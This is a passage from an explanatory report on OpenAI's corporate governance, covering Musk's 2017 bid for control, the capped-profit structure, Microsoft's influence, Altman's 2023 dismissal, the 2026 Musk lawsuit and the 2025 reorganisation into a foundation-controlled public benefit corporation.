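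Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to twelve members, or sixteen if the board ended up deciding the fate of the world. New directors would include investors' representatives and independent members. The table assumes that his four appointees vote together and ordinary decisions need a majority.

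| Directors | Musk's appointees | Share of votes | What they could do without allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 57% | Pass or block any ordinary decision |
| 8 | 4 | 50% | Block any ordinary decision |
| 9 | 4 | 44% | Neither |
| 12 | 4 | 33% | Neither |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | Neither |

Musk said 25% was the least influence he would be comfortable with. He also argued that the details would hardly matter, because sensible boards almost never have close votes. He wrote that "we should probably lose" if everyone else they had invited onto the board was against them.

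### How the board could stop growing

Under the plan, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, any two directors could block a candidate, so the four appointed by Musk could do so without anyone else's support.

He would have lost his majority when the eighth director joined and his power to block ordinary decisions when the ninth did. His appointees could have refused both directors. The rule applied to the particular person proposed, even if a new investor had been promised a seat, but his appointees could have kept the board at seven by rejecting every candidate.

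Any two of the other founders' three directors could also have used the rule to block Musk's allies. But if each side blocked the other's candidates, the board would have stayed at seven, with Musk's appointees in the majority. The same rule applied to removing directors, so two of his appointees could always have protected each other.

Selling shares would not have solved the problem. A round that sold 20% of the company would have cut a 55% stake to 44%, but Musk would have kept his contractual right to appoint four directors. A large investor might still have put pressure on him by refusing to invest without a board seat. That pressure would have been weak if he could fund the company himself or find investors who were happy for him to stay in charge.

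Musk may have chosen the rule only to keep unsuitable people off the board, and he may have meant to give up control. A more reliable plan would have reduced his power automatically. For example, his side could have lost two of its four seats after two years, leaving it with two of five votes even if nobody else had joined, or an independent panel could have filled any seat that stayed empty for three months.

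### Sutskever and Brockman's objection

OpenAI says it came close to accepting Musk's terms. On 20 September, just before a final commitment, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They said they had kept quiet about their concerns because they were afraid of damaging the relationship or losing the two men as partners.

They first argued that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". The board rule supports this premise, because he could stay in control just by withholding his consent to new directors, which would not break any agreement.

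They also questioned his intentions. Musk had said he did not want to control the finished AGI, but his behaviour suggested control was extremely important to him. He insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They inferred that he would choose to keep control once the company made real progress, whatever he intended in 2017.

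This inference is the least certain part of the argument, because someone can want clear authority in a young company and still be willing to give it up later. But the argument doesn't depend on predicting what Musk would do. OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and Musk himself feared that Demis Hassabis might create one at DeepMind. Sutskever and Brockman concluded that it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to, especially when another structure could avoid the risk.

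They had no such structure ready, at least not one that came with Musk's money. This was a practical weakness in their position, since turning him down might have left Google with even less competition. Musk could reasonably have replied that they were comparing his offer with an alternative that didn't exist.

They also rejected Musk's argument that their freedom to leave protected them. Once the company was on track to AGI, they said, it would matter more than any individual. If they left when the system was nearly finished, Musk would lose two researchers but would probably still have the code, the computers and most of the staff, so their leaving would not limit what he could do with the AGI.

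Two of the terms would also have weakened any threat by Sutskever or Brockman to resign. A founder who chose to leave would have lost his seat among the three common directors, and his vote with it. The final commitment was also linked to a non-solicit agreement, which normally stops people who leave from recruiting their former colleagues, so he might have had to go alone.

OpenAI's later history partly supports Musk on this point. The staff's threat to resign in November 2023 helped bring Altman back when the company was already very valuable. But those employees acted together and had an offer of jobs at Microsoft. Two founders without money or colleagues would have been in a much weaker position.

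Sutskever and Brockman also wrote in the email that they did not understand why the CEO title mattered so much to Altman, and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. They valued him as a counterweight to Musk, so removing either man would leave the other with less opposition.

They also criticised themselves. The hope of a financial return within two or three years had made them less willing to press Musk about control, because they thought their equity was good enough. That equity would therefore have given them a reason to accept an agreement they thought dangerous for everyone else.

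### Musk's reply and reasons

Musk answered nine minutes later. He told them to start their own venture or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he would be a fool "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Less than an hour later he added that his earlier offer was no longer available.

Musk's complaint had some merit. A donor to a nonprofit owns no share of it, so he could have paid for years of research and then watched the researchers take their skills and reputation to a company of their own. He was asking them to give up some freedom to leave, and they were asking him to give up control, but neither side had found a way to commit itself that the other trusted.

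According to OpenAI, Musk also justified his demands by saying that he had been burned before by not having full control, that he deserved most of the equity, and that he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. For a 55% stake to be worth $80 billion, with no further dilution, OpenAI would have had to be worth about $145 billion. These accounts come from his opponents in a lawsuit, but they are specific and consistent with the emails.

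The Mars plan served a public purpose of a kind, but a different one from OpenAI's. If a delay for safety had threatened the company's value, Musk would have had a reason to oppose the delay even while acting on his own sense of mission.

### The options after September

Altman said at once that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Over the next six months, the founders considered four ways to fund the research.

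| Option | Money in prospect | Who would have been in control | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remain a nonprofit | Tens or hundreds of millions | The nonprofit's board | Continued for the time being |
| Sell digital tokens | $10 billion target | OpenAI, through a for-profit subsidiary | Dropped in January 2018 |
| Join Tesla | $1 billion at first | Tesla, with Musk as chief executive | The team refused |
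| Sell equity with capped returns | First round mostly from Reid Hoffman | The nonprofit's board | Led to the 2019 structure |

#### Remaining a nonprofit

Brockman and Sutskever believed a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Altman was confident only of tens of millions. Zilis reported that Karnofsky disliked the move to a for-profit and might offer more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had not committed to it. Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need up to $150 million in 2018. At that rate, $100 million would have lasted about eight months.

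In October, according to OpenAI, Musk set new conditions for supporting the nonprofit. He wanted two more seats on its board, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and a non-solicit agreement. The board appears to have had about five members, so he would have controlled three votes out of seven and needed one more for a majority. Brockman and Sutskever did not agree. They worried about being stuck in an organisation that could not raise enough money while Musk remained free to start a competitor.

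In his notes from 6 November, Brockman ranked their preferences: a public benefit corporation with a suitable control structure, then a nonprofit with plenty of funding, then quitting to do something of their own. They preferred even the nonprofit to joining Tesla.

#### The token sale

According to OpenAI, Musk agreed in mid-January 2018 to a token sale that would raise $10 billion and said the founders had solved their long-term funding problem. The target was nearly 280 times what SingularityNET had raised a month earlier.

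Some of OpenAI's safety staff objected because they feared unintended effects. On 31 January Musk wrote that he would not support the sale, which he thought would cause "a massive loss of credibility" for OpenAI and everyone connected with it. Brockman replied that the other founders had been coming to the same view. A failed sale would have damaged the reputation OpenAI needed to recruit researchers and attract donors.

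#### Joining Tesla

Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run Tesla's work on self-driving, made the case for a merger with Tesla. He argued that OpenAI was burning cash and could never match Google, and that publishing its research might only help Google. Building a product from scratch would distract the researchers, and investors might push them in the wrong direction. Tesla already had cars, onboard computers and a supply chain. Karpathy argued that OpenAI could help it achieve full self-driving in two or three years, and that the profits would pay for AGI.

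Musk forwarded the email and called it "exactly right". He thought Tesla was the only path with any hope of competing with Google, though he put even its chances low.

Karpathy identified the funding problem correctly, but he worked for Musk, and his solution depended on Tesla having fully self-driving cars by early 2021, which it did not. He also doubted that OpenAI could attach itself to another large company, such as Apple or Amazon, because their cultures would not fit, but Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019.

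A merger would also have brought back the problem of control that had ended the September talks. Sutskever and Brockman had already objected to buying the chip company Cerebras through Tesla, because Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not match OpenAI's mission. A merger would have made the whole laboratory subject to that duty, with Musk as chief executive.

#### Capping investors' returns

Altman worked on a way to offer investors a large but limited return. In March 2018 he was considering a cap of 50 times the investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $500 million. Four or five large companies were interested, mainly because they wanted access to OpenAI's work. By April the plan was for an unusual kind of subsidiary to sell equity with a fixed maximum return.

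Musk's terms would have given him control of the laboratory through most of the shares, the top job and a board majority. Under the cap, investors in the new subsidiary could hope for a large gain without getting any of these.

Musk had left the board by then. He said he would pursue AGI at Tesla but supported the others' search for billions of dollars elsewhere. That December he gave them a 0% chance of mattering without a dramatic change and said they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

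### What each side said later

OpenAI says Musk stopped funding it midway through the talks, and that Reid Hoffman covered salaries and other running costs. It says the dispute was over its refusal to give one person absolute control. By its account, Musk agreed that a for-profit was necessary and left because he could not run it.

Musk says that he gave money to a charity and that Altman and Brockman then enriched themselves with it. In October 2022, after reports that OpenAI was worth about $20 billion, he texted Altman that this was "a bait and switch". Altman replied that OpenAI had offered Musk equity when it set up its for-profit arm and was still willing to give him some.

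Relations had been friendly in between, at least at times. In February 2023, the year before Musk sued, Altman texted him, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you", according to Fortune (2026).

In 2017, Musk did not insist that OpenAI remain only a nonprofit. According to notes of a September call, he asked how to move from a nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" that would be either a benefit corporation or an ordinary one. His wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose on 15 September. But Musk had agreed to a company that he expected to control, with the nonprofit still existing in some form. His agreement does not show that he would have accepted the same change without his involvement.

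Brockman and Sutskever were less open than OpenAI's account suggests. On 22 September, Zilis told Musk that the two men wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would need to guarantee they would stay. Six weeks later, Brockman wrote in his journal that "we truly want the b-corp" (benefit corporation). He also wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

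OpenAI points out that Brockman was explaining why they should not accept Musk's conditions, and that they never did. It also says they had told Musk and his staff what they preferred. The longer extract supports OpenAI's claim that Brockman was trying to avoid a false promise. But Brockman also expected Musk to say "correctly" that they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit without him, and Musk's lawyers had good reason to quote that line.

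### Musk v. OpenAI

The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. He did not seek any of the money for himself.

Brockman testified that, at a meeting in August 2017, the other founders refused to give Musk unequivocal control. Musk said "I decline", took a painting that Sutskever had commissioned for him and asked when Brockman would be leaving, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman testifies that Elon Musk demanded full control* (2026). Brockman said he had thought Musk was going to hit him, as reported in TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026).

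The refusal sounds firmer in this testimony than in the emails. Three weeks after the August meeting, Musk was still proposing detailed terms. Brockman and Sutskever wrote on 20 September that they had been ready to ignore the long-term questions about control while Altman stood his ground. They probably resisted in August, came close to giving in, and then changed their minds.

TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* adds that Musk stopped his regular donations but kept paying until 2020 for offices that OpenAI shared with Neuralink, his brain implant company. The rent may explain some of the difference between the $38 million cited at trial and OpenAI's figure of just under $45 million.

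Musk's lawyers concentrated on Brockman's motives. His stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion by the time of the trial, and in 2017 he had written in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" One of the lawyers, Steven Molo, asked why he had not given most of the stake to the nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The journal entry is evidence that Brockman thought about getting rich, but weaker evidence that money explains his break with Musk, since according to the September email, the prospect of wealth had made him readier to accept Musk's terms.

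Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that nobody is allowed to "steal a charity". He compared OpenAI's for-profit to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk had donated without conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google.

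On 18 May, after less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not decide between these arguments. Their finding was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported it (Michigan Public, 2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment because he had missed a three-year limit.

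Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, so the limitations period reached back to August 2021. Altman had sent him a draft announcement of the for-profit arm in March 2019. Musk's only recorded request was that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in that arm. Jurors could have concluded from that exchange that he knew about the plan well before the cutoff.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judge suggested he would struggle to win. No appeal ruling had been reported by early December 2026, so no court had decided whether his donations legally bound OpenAI to remain a nonprofit, or whether its founders broke a promise to him.

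### Warning signs in 2017

OpenAI could have measured its dependence on Musk before the talks began by calculating how long it could operate without his money. Suppose a laboratory spends $2.5 million a month, receives 70% of that from one donor and has $15 million in the bank. If that donor stops giving, the laboratory still receives $750,000 a month from others, but its savings run out in less than nine months, which may be too short to find other backers. OpenAI needed emergency help from Hoffman during the negotiation.

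The billion-dollar pledge was another warning. Musk had promised to cover any shortfall, but by 2017 he was surprised by how much of the cash he was providing. A founder who receives such a promise can immediately ask for a payment schedule. If the donor refuses, the laboratory should plan its hiring around the money it has received.

In August, Brockman and Sutskever noticed that Musk also wanted more control without promising more time. Their concern was sensible even if they trusted his intentions, because a chief executive who already runs several companies may make decisions without understanding the research, and Musk's decisions would have been hard to overrule.

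The two researchers were about to make a commitment that could have decided who controlled AGI, and they were still afraid to tell either Musk or Altman what worried them. Their silence may have been the clearest sign that the relationship was in trouble. Founders in that position can have a lawyer or an independent director raise objections, so that nobody has to risk a friendship.

When a backer promises to give up control later, a founder can also test the promise by asking for a date. Musk said his control would change quickly, and the others wanted it to end within two or three years, so a deadline should have been acceptable to both sides. But his written plan had no deadline, and his appointees could have stopped the board from growing.

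## Raising billions under a nonprofit board: OpenAI from 2019

After Musk left, OpenAI's other founders still needed billions of dollars, and they did not want to give a new backer the control they had refused him. In March 2019 they created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP. Its investors' returns would be capped, as Altman had planned in 2018, while the nonprofit's board kept control.

### The capped-profit company

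OpenAI (2019) called the new company "capped-profit". The first investors, including Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, could receive up to 100 times their money. Employees' returns were also capped, and the nonprofit would get any profit above the caps.

An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have paid $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. If it would have paid only $800 million, the investor would keep all of it.

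Such a high cap seldom costs an investor anything, because a stake would have to grow by 58% a year to reach it in ten years. The nonprofit would gain from the cap only if OpenAI succeeded on an extraordinary scale, but its founders had that outcome in mind.

The high cap also made up for investors' weak rights. Suppose a first-round investor puts in $10 million, sees a 2% chance of receiving the full $1 billion, and otherwise expects nothing. The stake is worth $20 million on average. If the investor also sees a 50% chance that the board will withhold the payout, the stake is still worth the $10 million invested. With a cap of ten times the investment, it would be worth $1 million.

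Investors and employees signed agreements that OpenAI's duty to its Charter, a published statement of principles, came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The company could also spend all its profits on research. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025), a later agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

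Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company. Those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts. Three of the eight directors in March 2019 were employees.

Later investors negotiated their own caps. Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. A lower multiple can still allow a larger payout if the investment is larger. A $10 million investment capped at 100 times can return up to $1 billion, while a $10 billion investment capped at nine times can return up to $90 billion. Each large round therefore added to what OpenAI might have to pay investors before the nonprofit received the surplus.

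### What Microsoft got instead of board seats

Microsoft committed $13 billion in three investments, in 2019, 2021 and 2023, and had paid $11.9 billion of it by June 2026, as 陆 reports in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (2026). The investments gave Microsoft no vote on the nonprofit's board. Microsoft had a non-voting observer there for less than a year and gave up the position in July 2024, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general.

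Microsoft's contracts gave it influence in other ways. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports Nadella's testimony that Microsoft received an exclusive licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI could still sell its own. Microsoft also earned money from OpenAI's cloud bills, a profit share and its equity. It could place 20 employees inside OpenAI, and will later be entitled to place one for every ten OpenAI employees. It could take part in "major decisions" that affected how it commercialised the technology.

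In the year to June 2026, Microsoft's revenue from its commercial agreements with OpenAI was $24.1 billion, about twice its total investment in the company. Much of that revenue presumably went on running data centres, but Microsoft could still earn a great deal from OpenAI without waiting for a return on its shares.

The nonprofit's board kept the right to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms would not cover such a system, according to VentureBeat. This exclusion was meant to keep the most powerful technology from investors, however much they had paid for earlier versions.

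The definition of AGI left much open to dispute, and both companies had money at stake. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at roughly 20% of revenue. If OpenAI's revenue were $20 billion a year, declaring AGI would save it $4 billion annually. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to object.

OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing. Semafor reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's contract barred it from taking its technology to another of the few cloud companies large enough to train its models. A laboratory with a six-month lead would fall three months behind its rivals if moving to a new cloud stopped its work for nine months, even if the new supplier charged the same price.

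A supplier in that position can discourage decisions it dislikes without having a vote on them. Nobody has shown that Microsoft threatened to cut OpenAI off, but OpenAI's directors could understand the risk without a threat. During the November 2023 crisis, Nadella told On with Kara Swisher (2023), "We are below them, above them, around them," and said Microsoft had the people, computing, data and legal rights to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

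### The dismissal of Sam Altman

By November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A majority of the board could dismiss the chief executive without consulting investors.

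On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman and also removed Brockman from the board. In public they said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Sutskever had given the outsiders a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. According to Fortune (2026), Toner later testified that there had been no single cause, and that the board's concerns included Altman's honesty and his resistance to its oversight. Brockman resigned from the company, and Mira Murati became interim chief executive.

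By Saturday, investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were working to bring Altman back. Thrive was also preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, according to press reports at the time. Employees who had expected to sell some of their shares might now lose the chance.

On Sunday, Altman returned to OpenAI's offices for talks. The board refused to reinstate him and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the video-streaming service Twitch. That night Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023) announced the offer and also said Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI and looked forward to working with Shear.

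On Monday, staff published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. About 500 people had signed at first and more than 700 by the afternoon (Engadget, *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, 2023). By the end of the day, 747 of 770 had signed, or 97% (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). Sutskever was one of the signers. Some investors were considering legal action, and rival companies were trying to recruit OpenAI's staff and customers. Nadella, whom the dismissal had taken by surprise, said OpenAI's governance had to change (Jones, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing*, 2023).

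The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair of a new board. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him, and D'Angelo stayed. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Sutskever later called his change of mind "a Hail Mary" in testimony, saying he had feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI.

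### Why formal control was not enough

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court or shareholder overruled them. They could have kept Shear in the job for as long as they liked, but they could not make anyone work for him.

Suppose that the directors valued an intact OpenAI with a new chief executive at 10, and OpenAI with Altman back at 6. They valued a mass move to Microsoft at only 2, because the nonprofit would have no authority over the work there. If *q* is the probability that the staff carry out their threat, holding out is worth

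10(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 10 − 8*q*.

This is more than 6 only if *q* is below 50%. On Monday evening the directors were still willing to find out whether the staff would really leave, according to a person who spoke to the Financial Times. But with 97% of the staff supporting the letter, the directors would have needed strong grounds to think most were bluffing.

Microsoft's offer made the threat worse for the board. It gave employees somewhere to go together, so they were more likely to leave. It also meant that the same people would continue the work at a company that had no obligation to the mission. If the staff had instead scattered among many companies, the directors might have valued that outcome at 5. They could then have held out as long as *q* was below 80%.

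According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the staff letter alleged that the directors had told executives that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. A nonprofit founded to make AGI safe might reasonably prefer closing its laboratory to building something dangerous. But Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's existing technology, so closing OpenAI would not have stopped the research.

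Musk's lawyer argued at the 2026 trial that Nadella had been instrumental in bringing Altman back and choosing the new board. Nadella denied demanding Altman's return and said Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a company or joining Google or Musk, Courthouse News reported. Microsoft's interests were therefore safe whether it kept a partner led by someone it trusted or hired the people it had paid to support.

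The employees' motives are harder to judge. Many had a large financial interest in ending the crisis quickly, since their shares would have been almost worthless if OpenAI had collapsed. OpenAI later called it outrageous to suggest that they had acted only for money. Employees could also have believed in Altman, disliked the way the board had acted or wanted to keep working with their colleagues. Their signatures on the letter don't show how much the share sale mattered compared with these other reasons.

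The directors weakened their position by explaining so little. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from them and called the handling of the affair "amateur city". The board appointed two interim chief executives in three days, which suggests it had not settled on a successor. A fuller explanation might have persuaded some staff to wait, although it could have exposed the people who had complained about Altman.

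Better contracts could have helped more. A promise by Microsoft not to recruit OpenAI's staff, or a right for OpenAI to use a second cloud provider, would have improved the board's odds without giving it more votes.

In the following months, OpenAI added five independent directors, adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. The nonprofit still controlled the company, but the risk of using that control against the chief executive was now clear.

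### The pressure for ordinary shares

The capped structure had helped OpenAI raise billions of dollars, but investors were becoming less willing to accept it. In the 2025 letter, OpenAI says that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent rounds because it could not offer them ordinary, easily understood shares, and that those who did invest did so on the condition that the structure change. OpenAI was arguing for the changes, so it had reason to stress the difficulty. Still, an investor expecting to triple their money might object to caps and a mission-first board even if the caps were unlikely to apply.

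In December, OpenAI (2024) announced that its board was considering a new structure in which the company's success would pay for a stronger nonprofit. Under the plan, the company would become a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit would no longer oversee it. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the conversion, describes the proposed nonprofit as an entirely separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety.

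A group of former employees objected in a court filing in Musk's lawsuit, calling the nonprofit's control a "fundamental safeguard" that had also helped OpenAI recruit. At the trial a year later, a witness named Campbell questioned whether OpenAI had to raise so much money. She said large amounts of computing were necessary for commercial products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). In its Charter, OpenAI takes the opposite view, that it has to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society.

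Others asked what the nonprofit would be paid for giving up control. Robert Weissman, a lawyer who helps lead the consumer group Public Citizen, estimated in October 2024 that control alone was worth at least $30 billion, according to The Markup (2025). Eyes On OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent charity. The coalition's precedent was Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that began as a nonprofit. In the 1990s, after moving assets into a for-profit subsidiary, Blue Cross gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*.

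These critics could not veto the plan, but two state attorneys general could challenge it. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in OpenAI's case all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. After they pressed for changes, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control of the new company.

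### The October 2025 reorganisation

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no caps. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the stakes at closing as 26% for the foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for current and former employees and other investors. The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

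The foundation controls the company through a separate class of stock, called Class N, rather than through its 26% economic stake. As long as the foundation holds this stock, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the foundation's written approval before the company can change its mission, sell itself or, with limited exceptions, issue new shares that vote on directors. New investors can dilute the foundation's claim on profits without reducing these powers.

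The attorneys general also set safety conditions, listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit and can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings but does not sit on its board.

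The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its own powers. That would give the state time to go to court. However, the agreement lets the foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N stock.

To illustrate the financial exchange, suppose the old caps together would have entitled investors and staff to $500 billion. This figure is invented, and the table leaves out dilution, the nonprofit's own capped stake and any extra shares the nonprofit may receive later.

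| Total paid out to all owners | Nonprofit under the caps | Foundation with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | Nothing | $104 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $520 billion |

The foundation does better under the new terms if OpenAI is a moderate success by these standards, and worse if it is an enormous one, which is the case the caps were meant for. A cautious charity might well prefer the new terms, since they provide something in many more outcomes. But OpenAI said in its 2019 announcement that, if it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe investors and staff. If that forecast is right, the nonprofit gave up far more than it gained.

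The foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or about 16.6% a year. The warrant restores part of the foundation's old claim on the gains from extreme success, although OpenAI has not said how many shares the foundation would get.

### OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2026

The reorganisation came with a new Microsoft contract (OpenAI, 2025) that weakened the AGI clause. The two companies changed their terms again in April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

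| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring AGI | The nonprofit's board decides | An expert panel must confirm OpenAI's declaration | No effect on revenue payments |
| Microsoft's licence | Excludes AGI | Covers models through 2032, including after AGI | Runs through 2032 but is not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue payments | Stop at AGI | Stop once the panel confirms AGI | Continue through 2030, up to a total cap |
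| Use of other clouds | Restricted | Allowed for some products | Allowed for all products |

The expert panel corrected one weakness in the original clause, which had made OpenAI the sole judge of an event that would save it money. But by then the clause protected much less, because Microsoft had gained access to post-AGI models, the one asset the nonprofit had held back in 2019.

OpenAI gained more freedom in return. In February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to use large numbers of Amazon's chips. OpenAI had also made a deal to use Google's cloud the previous summer, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft remained a major supplier because OpenAI had promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, but it could no longer stop OpenAI from using other suppliers. The two companies also compete more openly. The 2025 contract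 lets Microsoft pursue AGI without OpenAI, and Microsoft released seven models of its own in June 2026.

If the foundation fired a chief executive today, it would have more computing suppliers to turn to than the directors had in 2023. The staff could still leave, and Microsoft could still hire them and use OpenAI's models. OpenAI may list on the stock market, and the dismissal of Musk's lawsuit in May removed one obstacle to a listing. Public shareholders could not vote on the directors unless the foundation agreed, but a falling share price would quickly reduce the value of employees' shares.

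The foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more. It made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), or roughly $1 for every $4,000 of assets. That figure is a poor guide to its future giving, because it had owned the shares for only two months and shares in a private company are not easy to turn into cash.

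### Was the mission protected or sold?

Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser for her review and concluded that the mission would still take priority. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

The attorneys general have a good case on the legal powers. The foundation can block a sale, protect the mission clause and replace the whole board. The separate charity proposed in 2024 could have done none of these things. An ordinary public benefit corporation also offers less protection, since its shareholders can vote to drop its public benefit purpose. As a large shareholder, the foundation can sue if the company's directors fail to balance the mission against profit.

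But the duty to the mission is narrower than it was. In 2019 the Charter came first in every decision. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, an essay on the May 2025 letter, argues that the new structure could replace this duty with one to balance the mission against profit. The later conditions prevent that on safety and security, but not on other questions. If OpenAI could offer its best model free in poor countries at a cost of $1 billion in profit, the directors could still do so, but they would have to weigh shareholders' interests, which the 2019 documents had placed second. Disputes may also arise over which decisions concern safety or security. A plan to show advertisements to teenagers, for instance, could count as a safety question or a commercial one.

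Weissman's objection is about whether the nonprofit would be willing to overrule the company, not whether it legally could. The nonprofit did try to overrule the company's management in November 2023, which partly answers the objection, but the attempt failed and most of the directors behind it lost their seats. Their replacements have good reason to be wary of trying again.

The overlap between the two boards adds to this doubt. OpenAI's published list in November 2026 named eleven foundation directors, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. According to its description of the structure, all the current directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. People who approve a plan as directors of the company are unlikely to reject it as directors of the foundation. The attorneys general required a second foundation director who was not on the company's board within a year.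 That deadline passed in October, but OpenAI's page still described the change as yet to come. The page may have been out of date.

The critics are also right that the nonprofit's claim on everything above the caps and its power to withhold AGI from Microsoft were valuable, and that it sold them. Whether the price was fair depends on how likely extreme success seemed in 2025. The advisers could value OpenAI's shares by what investors were paying for them, but there was no market price for an outcome in which, as OpenAI had warned, money might no longer mean much.

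The safety committee's record would be better evidence of the foundation's independence than its legal powers are. The California agreement requires the company to publish a report on its mission at least once a year. If those reports listed the releases the committee had delayed or changed, and what each delay cost, outsiders could start to test Weissman's claim.

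## Separating votes from money: Anthropic's share classes and trust

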